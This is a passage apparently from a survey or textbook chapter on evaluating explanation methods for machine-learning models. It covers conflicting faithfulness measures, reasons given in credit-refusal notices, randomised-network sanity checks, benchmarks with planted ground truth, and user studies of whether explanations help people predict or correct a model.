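| Maximum sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The second measure is Selbæk and Hammer's own. It predicts the model's output for a new input by reading each feature's contribution off that feature's curve and adding up the contributions, then compares the prediction with the model's actual output. They found no significant difference between this measure and faithfulness correlation.

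Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features, so there is no reason to expect them to detect unfaithful explanations. But benchmarks often report them beside faithfulness, and here a better result on either measure usually did not mean a better explanation.

The result for infidelity is more surprising. Selbæk and Hammer explain that shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores, which are largely what infidelity tests. The units may also matter, because the formula multiplies each score by a change in the feature and so treats the score as a slope. A SHAP score is a contribution measured from a reference, and it can even have the opposite sign to the slope. If Selbæk and Hammer applied the formula directly to contributions, part of the failure comes from this mismatch.

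The test is better at showing that a measure fails to track faithfulness than at proving that it succeeds. Maximum sensitivity passed, probably because noisy curves are jagged, even though it measures only robustness, which a method can achieve by explaining every decision identically.

How closely two measures agree also depends on how researchers compare them. Across all datasets, models and methods, the rank correlation between Selbæk and Hammer's measure and infidelity was only 0.12. Ranking the four explanation methods for one model at a time, which is the comparison a developer needs, gave an average correlation of 0.43.

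*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents, found that several faithfulness measures, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, rank explanation methods similarly. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the measures could share a weakness, since the three named here all score the model on inputs with features removed. Two other measures, monotonicity and one abbreviated "infin" (apparently infidelity), didn't correlate with the rest.

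A developer can also design an explainer to do well on a particular measure. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the insertion and deletion curves. *Learn to Rank* reports additional measures, partly to show that its method's success isn't an artefact of what it optimised. These checks are necessary because optimisation may select pixels whose removal makes an image especially strange, and the curves alone can't distinguish those from pixels that mattered to the model's decision.

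### Three choices behind eight measures

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement isn't measurement error. They break a measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with $x$, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right],$$

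where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments. They rebuild eight measures this way, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Faithfulness correlation combines its results by a correlation, and the other seven take an average. In the table, PGI and PGU are the "prediction gaps" on important and unimportant features.

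| Measure | Claim it tests | Altered inputs | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The scores predict changes in output | Chosen perturbations | Small squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The scores track changes in output | Random sets of features replaced | Larger total scores, larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | The decision depended on the named features | Named features removed | Large fall |
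| AOPC | The top features matter most | More and more top features altered | Large fall |
| PGI | Disturbing the top features matters | Noise added to top features | Large change, up or down |
| Sufficiency | The named features were enough | Only named features kept | Small fall |
| Insertion area | The top features soon restore the output | More and more top features restored | High score |
| PGU | The other features hardly matter | Noise added to the others | Small change |

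ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

To prove that exact calculations can still conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features. They give three attributions for one input, whose score is 20, and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the top two features of each attribution.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
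|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best by one measure. The comparison has no sampling error, and the model isn't unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues place faithfulness between temperature, whose measures can disagree because instruments are imperfect, and fairness, whose measures can disagree because people have rival ideas of what it is. Everyone who uses the eight measures agrees that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but this requirement is incomplete until someone specifies the claim. An explanation that cites "income" leaves open whether income was necessary or sufficient for the decision. A list of scores can be read as exact predictions, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features.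 On this view, no measure is correct in general, and the choice of measure should depend on which claim people will take the explanation to make when they use it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing these reasons, and the bank later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses an approved applicant's profile as a reference. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the rejected applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

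Although the procedure is meant to select reasons rather than measure faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks all possible notices of a fixed length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. This version repeatedly switches some of the refused applicant's factors to the reference values. A notice scores well if the predicted risk falls further when more of its reasons are among the factors switched. By making its choices, the bank therefore also decides what makes a notice faithful.

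The first of these is the reference, and changing it can change the main reason given for a decision. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 to an applicant's risk score, and every 10 percentage points of available credit in use add 0.5. An applicant who has three missed payments and uses 70 per cent of her credit is refused. Compared with someone barely approved, who has one missed payment and uses 60 per cent, her missed payments account for 2 points and her credit use for 0.5, so missed payments are the main reason. Compared with an ideal customer, who has no missed payments and uses no credit, her missed payments account for 3 points and her credit use for 3.5, so credit use is the main reason.

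Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting favours a reference close to the boundary between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused applicants instead of approving them, and is supposed to show them where they fell short. The official interpretation of the regulation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the official interpretation also accepts comparison with the average of all applicants.

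The treatment of joint effects is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

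Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it can miss penalties that factors cause jointly. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes it to neither. The same issue arose with the AND and OR rules, but here the choice of ranking method determines what a lender tells people. The regulation forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't define how to divide a joint effect between factors, and lenders don't have to say how a factor counted against someone.

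The setting supports one choice and leaves another open. Shanklin and colleagues postpone the questions of assessment and aggregation, so even this well-documented case still lacks a complete measure.

### Are the measures unreliable?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' verdict on current measures and Shanklin and colleagues' defence of plurality are both partly right. When comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree about the OR rule, neither is wrong, because they test different claims. Access to a transparent model doesn't remove the disagreement, because anyone can read the OR rule and still not know which claim the explanation "income" was meant to express. Tests against the "true" explanation of a decision tree have the same problem, since a measure may fail one by correctly testing a different claim.

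But the measures don't disagree only because they test different claims. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour was meant to test the same claim, yet it changed which method ranked first. Blurring a saliency map adds no information about the model, yet it raised ROAR scores. In these cases the measure responds to something other than what it is supposed to measure. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of reference can sometimes be an ordinary source of error, and they don't claim that every measure is valid.

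Their formal conditions are also too loose to exclude bad measures. They would admit comprehensiveness with its sign reversed, which gives an explanation a high score when removing its features makes no difference to the model's output. Only the argument about what the explanation is for can rule out such a measure, and the credit case shows that this argument may not fully specify a measure.

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, and Sarpong and Commey add that researchers should report the disagreements among them. This is sensible for researchers comparing methods, as long as they keep the results separate and the measures have passed basic checks such as Selbæk and Hammer's. It is less suitable for a lender, which could compute all eight measures and publish the one its notices pass. The lender would have much less room to do this if it had to state, before computing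 any scores, what its notices claim and which measure tests that claim.

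## Can explanations be tested against a known answer?

Even if a lender states what its notices claim, it can't look up whether a particular notice is right. Researchers can score a model's predictions against labels, such as "truck" for a photograph of a truck, but nobody has a label for why a network answered "truck". Experts can't reliably supply one, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may use a pattern in the data that people haven't discovered. An expert might then reject a correct explanation as well as accept a wrong one. Editing real inputs to test an explanation isn't fully reliable either, because the model may react to how unusual the edited input is.

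Researchers test explanation methods on artificial cases whose answer they set in advance. They either apply a method to a network that has learned nothing, so there is no learned mechanism to find, or plant a mechanism and check whether the method finds it.

### Scrambling a network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a saliency map can't explain what a network has learned if destroying that learning leaves the map unchanged. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should also differ from the original network's.

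The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM highlights regions using the gradient of the output with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It also computes a gradient but discards negative values while working back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector and hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

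With Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the object remained visible. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a reference. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the reference is black, every background pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape stays visible. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation even when the network was trained on random labels.

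### Problems with the test

A saliency map can also be the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network responds mainly to the digit, and a random one may too, so a good method could highlight the digit for both.

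They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of classes determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient passed too, so the revised test gave no reason to prefer either method.

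This evidence consists of example maps rather than measured similarities. It shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the model, but not how much they depend on it for ordinary photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified a different fault, in the way researchers measure whether a map has changed. A common measure of the similarity between maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

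$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are identical, this equals 1. If they are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, and the factor is close to zero when $C$ is small. A method that returned random scores would therefore do extremely well, because its maps would change completely. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

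Scrambling from the output downwards also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the early layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no choice of weights in the later layers can make the grass matter, so a faithful explanation has to give it a score of zero both before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. Binder and colleagues found that scrambling a single layer in such a network left many of its class scores close to their original values, in which case an explanation should change little too. Scrambling every layer removes most of this problem, but noisy explanations keep their advantage.

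Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy. Such tests have their own faults, so the conflict alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The point about noise is harder to answer, since nobody would accept random scores as an explanation. Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model.

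The results for Integrated Gradients depended partly on how researchers displayed its scores. Binder and colleagues cite later work in which the method passed the test once researchers kept the signs of the scores instead of taking absolute values.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea from saliency maps to other kinds of explanation. In the earlier example of BERT with random weights, the analysis reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and tested each direction for a correlation with the sentiment of the film reviews. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one test in twenty finds a correlation by chance, so an analyst who runs many tests will normally find some "sentiment directions".

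Correcting for the number of tests removes those correlations, but it doesn't explain why a classifier trained on the random activations could predict sentiment. This was probably possible because different words still produce different activations in a random network, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review. The classifier can learn to link those activations to sentiment even if the network itself computes nothing about sentiment.

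More elaborate methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in language models with random weights. It also cites exhaustive searches of small random networks that found many incompatible mechanisms, and the flexible maps, described earlier, that matched an algorithm to random language models. Methods that intervene on a network's activations can therefore still produce false findings.

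The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. The researcher chooses a measure of success $T$, such as the accuracy of a classifier or how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the results for $B$ randomised copies, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

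If two of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5 per cent threshold if none of them does as well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested three claims about what language models represent by comparing the trained model with 100 randomised copies for each claim. For sentiment, classifiers reading any layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. For the third claim, that the small model Pythia-160m represents where places are, the copies kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and passing them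 through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers accounted for clearly more than that, so the trained layers had added information about location.

The random copies changed the conclusions because they separate what a network computes from what is already in its input. In a comparison with guessing, both count as the network's contribution. But the sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because the test used 1,000 sentences and averaged activations, and a more sensitive test might have confirmed the upward trend in the later layers.

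### What passing the control means

A finding that passes probably depends on something the network learned, but it can still be wrong about what that is. A classifier may detect information in the activations that the network never uses. A circuit may also be incomplete. In the earlier loan network with two redundant neurons, the circuit containing only A leaves out B, but it would still pass if no random copy of the network contained a circuit that did as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing the false findings that fail this test "a low bar".

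A finding can also pass the test by chance. At a 5 per cent threshold, up to one in twenty findings from random computation will pass, so a researcher who tests hundreds of neurons needs to correct for the number of tests.

What a pass shows depends on which copies of the model the researcher used. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered. Keeping the word representations and randomising the other weights, as in the Pythia experiment, tests what the later layers add. Randomising one block tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy can help to show when a structure appeared during training. A report that a finding "beat the random baseline" is therefore incomplete without a description of the copies used.

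An explanation that fails this test can still be true. A map that highlights the digit for both a trained and a random network may be right about both. But failure does show that the analysis gives no evidence of a learned mechanism, which is a serious problem for someone who claims to have found one.

### Planting an answer

A planted answer can test whether an explanation is right, rather than only whether it depends on training. The simplest version uses synthetic data:

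1. Choose some features and write a rule that turns them into a label.
2. Generate many inputs and label them with the rule.
3. Train a model and check that it predicts well on new inputs.
4. Explain the model's decisions and compare the explanations with the rule.

The last step assumes that the model learned the planted rule, but a model can be accurate without learning it. Suppose the rule approves anyone with adequate income, and the people in the generated data have adequate savings exactly when they have adequate income. A model that uses only savings would make no mistakes. A faithful explanation of its decisions would name savings, and the benchmark would mark that explanation wrong. A badly trained model causes the same problem, as in the earlier test of averaged explanations.

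One solution is to skip training and use the rule itself as the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that this gives full control over the decision process. However, the approach can test only explanation methods that need just inputs and outputs, and it doesn't show how those methods are affected by the irregularities of a learned model.

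Another solution is to plant a shortcut in the training data and confirm that the model uses it. A researcher could put a watermark on every training photograph of a truck and on no others. After training, she would add the watermark to photographs of dogs and remove it from photographs of trucks. When this changes the model's decision, an explanation of its decision on the watermarked version should highlight the watermark. She has a known answer only for these photographs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a related design that pastes objects onto photographs of scenes. A model that names the object and a model that names the scene should then have different explanations for the same picture.

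### Birds with removable parts

The dataset in *FunnyBirds* (2023) derives the answer from the model's own behaviour. It contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the combination of parts determines the species. Because a program draws the birds, a researcher can delete a beak and show exactly the background that was behind it. The importance of part $S_j$ is the resulting fall in the model's score for the species:

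$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain, the training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. This deals with the main objection to deleting parts of real photographs. The reference explanation is also valid for a poor model, since it records what the model does rather than the rule that defines the species.

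Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, time series and tabular data. They turned the birds into silhouettes, which left 47 species because some had differed only in colour. They turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. To find a part's importance in the series, they removed the part from the picture and traced the outline again. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's importance was the change in output when its value fell by one step.

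They tested nine methods, but not every method on every kind of data. The table shows the average overlap between each method's scores and the reference explanation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
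| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

RISE covers random parts of the input and records the effect. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with its activations for a reference input. T-SHAP adapts Shapley values to time series. LORE normally explains a decision with rules, so the researchers converted its output into scores.

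No method did well everywhere, and the ranking of the silhouette methods depended on how the researchers compared the scores. LIME came last by overlap but first by a measure of whether the scores separate important pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME reached 0.93 on that measure and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the others scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of the picture, which separated the bird from the background. So the two methods could do well without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

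Some of the differences probably come from the settings. LIME ran the model on 1,500 altered copies of each silhouette, but KernelSHAP ran it on only 25. In the time series, KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, although neighbouring points usually belong to the same part of the bird. Its near-zero result there is poor evidence about Shapley values in general.

### A correct answer to another question

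The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the reference explanation measures what happens when a feature falls by 0.01, which is almost the definition of a slope. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP compared the input with a baseline of zero, so they measured the effect of a different change.

For example, suppose a model's output is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(0.1, 0.9)$. Lowering each feature in turn by one step of 0.01 reduces the output by 0.02 and 0.01, so the reference explanation gives the first feature two thirds of the importance. The gradient, $(2, 1)$, gives the same proportions. Integrated Gradients gives contributions of 0.2 and 0.9, which are correct when the input is compared with zero. But after each list is rescaled to add up to 1, the overlap between Integrated Gradients and the reference explanation is only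 0.52.

Removing whole parts one at a time can miss parts that are each sufficient for the decision, as with the OR rule earlier. If a network could recognise a bird from its beak alone or its tail alone, removing either one would change nothing, and the reference explanation would give both a score of zero. An explanation that named the beak would score badly, even though the beak was sufficient for the decision. Where several explanations are correct, a fair benchmark has to either accept any of them or state which claim it is testing and compare only methods that make that claim.

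### Features that help without being informative

The choice of claim also determines how a benchmark treats suppressors, which are features that improve a prediction even though they are independent of the target. Haufe and colleagues cite several benchmarks where researchers know which features are associated with the target, including image tasks with suppressors, a text dataset for studying gender bias, and brain scans with artificial lesions. These benchmarks count it as an error when an explanation assigns importance to a suppressor.

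A benchmark based on removal would instead give SHAP full marks in the earlier suppressor example, because replacing each feature in turn by its average of zero gives a reference explanation identical to the SHAP scores. A benchmark based on association would penalise SHAP for giving the suppressor any importance. Haufe and colleagues similarly criticise faithfulness tests for rewarding methods that highlight suppressors, since removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

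Which methods perform best also depends on this choice. Haufe and colleagues report that extensions of Pattern to more complicated models outperformed existing methods on benchmarks with non-linear data. Pattern is designed to ignore suppressors, so this is evidence that the extensions work as intended, not that they describe the model's function better. The same review cites a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking features whether those features were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. This result is more damaging, because it is hard to think of a purpose for which anyone would want such a bias.

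### From artificial cases to real models

A method that succeeds on invented birds may still fail on real photographs. Rankings varied within the 2026 framework too, where LIME came second on time series and last on tabular data. The tabular task had only three features, and the silhouettes had no colour or texture. Training a network on birds with missing parts makes the reference explanation more trustworthy, but makes the network less like one trained on ordinary pictures. More realistic data, such as real brain scans with artificial lesions, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

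Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks offer only partial validation, since no set of artificial cases can cover every real situation. Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out claims. If a method is claimed to always find the feature a model relies on, a single planted feature that it misses disproves the claim, even if the example is artificial.

Yona and Greenfeld suggest using engineered tasks to choose a method for a particular job, rather than to accept or reject methods in general. For example, a developer who worries that her model for reading X-rays relies on hospital markings could add an artificial marking to her training images. She could then train a copy of the model on them, confirm that it uses the marking, and see which methods reveal it. The results would be better evidence for her purpose than a ranking of methods based on bird images. But she would learn only about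 markings like the one she planted, and her real model might rely on a shortcut she hadn't thought of.

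## Do explanations help people predict, correct or use a model?

If an explanation method highlights a hospital marking on an X-ray, the developer benefits only if she notices the highlight and acts on it. Experiments with people test whether such benefits occur. Explanations often make people more willing to accept a model's output, but seldom make them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

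### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divide the evaluation of explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks and real users. To test a system that supports diagnosis, for example, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends asking doctors to make diagnoses with it and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline.
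- Human-grounded evaluation uses people but simplifies the task. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), participants might choose between two explanations or predict the model's output.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people. The feature-removal measures described earlier belong here.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims that explanations help doctors therefore needs to test them with doctors, which may be why so few papers include user studies. Cheaper tests are useful early on, but explanations that succeed in one kind of test may fail in another.

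### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Some early tests instead asked people to predict the output that the explanation described, which was too easy. LIME's explanations include the predicted probability, so participants could read off the answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by testing people on inputs other than the explained ones. They also measured how well people did without explanations and required an answer to every question. Finally, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

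The study collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, some of whom were tested twice. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

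The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, grouped by type of data and then by type of test. Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 63 per cent of the time on text and 71 per cent on tabular data. Bold marks statistically significant results.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
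| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar example (prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Path to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Even the two significant results are weak evidence. The 95 per cent interval for LIME on tabular data runs from about 2 to 20 points, and among 20 comparisons we would expect about one to reach significance by chance. Participants also answered the same questions twice, so practice could have helped them, although the small changes for most methods suggest it didn't help much. The wide intervals mean the other methods could have useful effects that the study was too small to detect.

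A correct explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one such failure, the model rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the model rated it negative. The anchor applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the altered one. Across all the methods, participants who had seen explanations predicted the altered review's rating correctly in only 7 of 13 answers.

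### Using the model to make a decision

People can also become better at predicting a model's output without making better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from the presentation. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

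Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the price themselves. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it, $u_a$ the participant's own estimate and $a$ the actual price, the main measures were

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \quad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|, \quad \text{prediction error} = |a - u_a|.$$

People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate on average than people without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

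The formula made large mistakes on unusual apartments. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made the best estimates, and those who could see the formula made the worst. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, so unfaithfulness can't have caused these failures.

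Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This suggests a short warning about an unusual input may help more than a full account of the model.

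### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

Whether explanations appear to help also depends on the comparison. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51 per cent accurate alone and 75 per cent accurate with an AI system that explained its advice. But the system alone was 87 per cent accurate, so involving people made the decisions less accurate.

Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported this comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, choosing tasks on which people and the AI had similar accuracy. (Mohit Bansal, of the simulation study, is a different researcher.) The 1,626 participants judged either beer or book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether it was right. The table gives the results for beer reviews.

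| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person shown the AI's advice and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with an explanation of the advice | 88% |

A person and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding an explanation did not improve their performance further. The same was true in the other two tasks, and explanations written by a researcher did not do significantly better than the words LIME highlighted.

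On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the advice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects partly offset each other in the average. Suppose the AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 2 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 10 points more likely to accept wrong advice. They gain about 1.7 correct decisions and lose 1.6, so their overall accuracy hardly changes.

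The law questions show most clearly how plausible explanations can mislead. A researcher wrote an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so the explanations did not describe the model's computation, but they could still persuade people. The book reviews were an exception, since explanations there made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the reviews were obvious enough for participants to learn to rely on it less.

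If the AI is much more accurate than the person, accepting its advice more often, right or wrong, will improve the person's decisions even if the explanation contains nothing useful. This probably accounts for some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance. When people rely on AI too little, an explanation can improve their decisions simply by being persuasive, but so could accurate information about the AI's success rate.

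### What the control group should see

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that receives everything else, including the model's prediction and confidence. Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included saliency maps. This improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than the maps.

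A study of joint decisions also needs to measure how accurate the person and the model are separately, to show whether the combination is worth using. Everyone should see the same cases, including enough wrong predictions to measure how people respond to them. Another group could receive meaningless explanations, to test whether people respond to the content of an explanation or simply to having one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the system performed.

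### Looking for a planted fault

A developer debugging a model wants to know whether to trust it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition models. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some models worked normally and others had planted faults. The table shows the median ratings for three models.

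| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but more because its predictions were wrong than because of the maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. In a separate test without participants, a model that distinguished birds from dogs had learned to use the background, and the maps did highlight it. An explanation can therefore contain the right information without leading people to the right decision.

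The maps would have been little help in finding the mislabelled training images themselves. Adebayo and colleagues trained one model with the correct label for an image and another with the wrong one, and the two models' maps of that image looked similar under every method tested. The human study was small. All participants saw maps, so it can't show whether they would have judged the models differently if they had seen only the predictions.

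An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether people know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often help people confirm a shortcut they already suspect, but seem poor at revealing an unexpected one. For example, a developer who suspects that a model relies on hospital markings can check whether the maps highlight them, but one who doesn't may see a highlighted corner of the image and not realise what it means.

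### Satisfaction and trust

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than measuring what they do with it, but their answers can be misleading. Hase and Bansal's participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The study found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more helpful, although it couldn't rule out a modest relationship.

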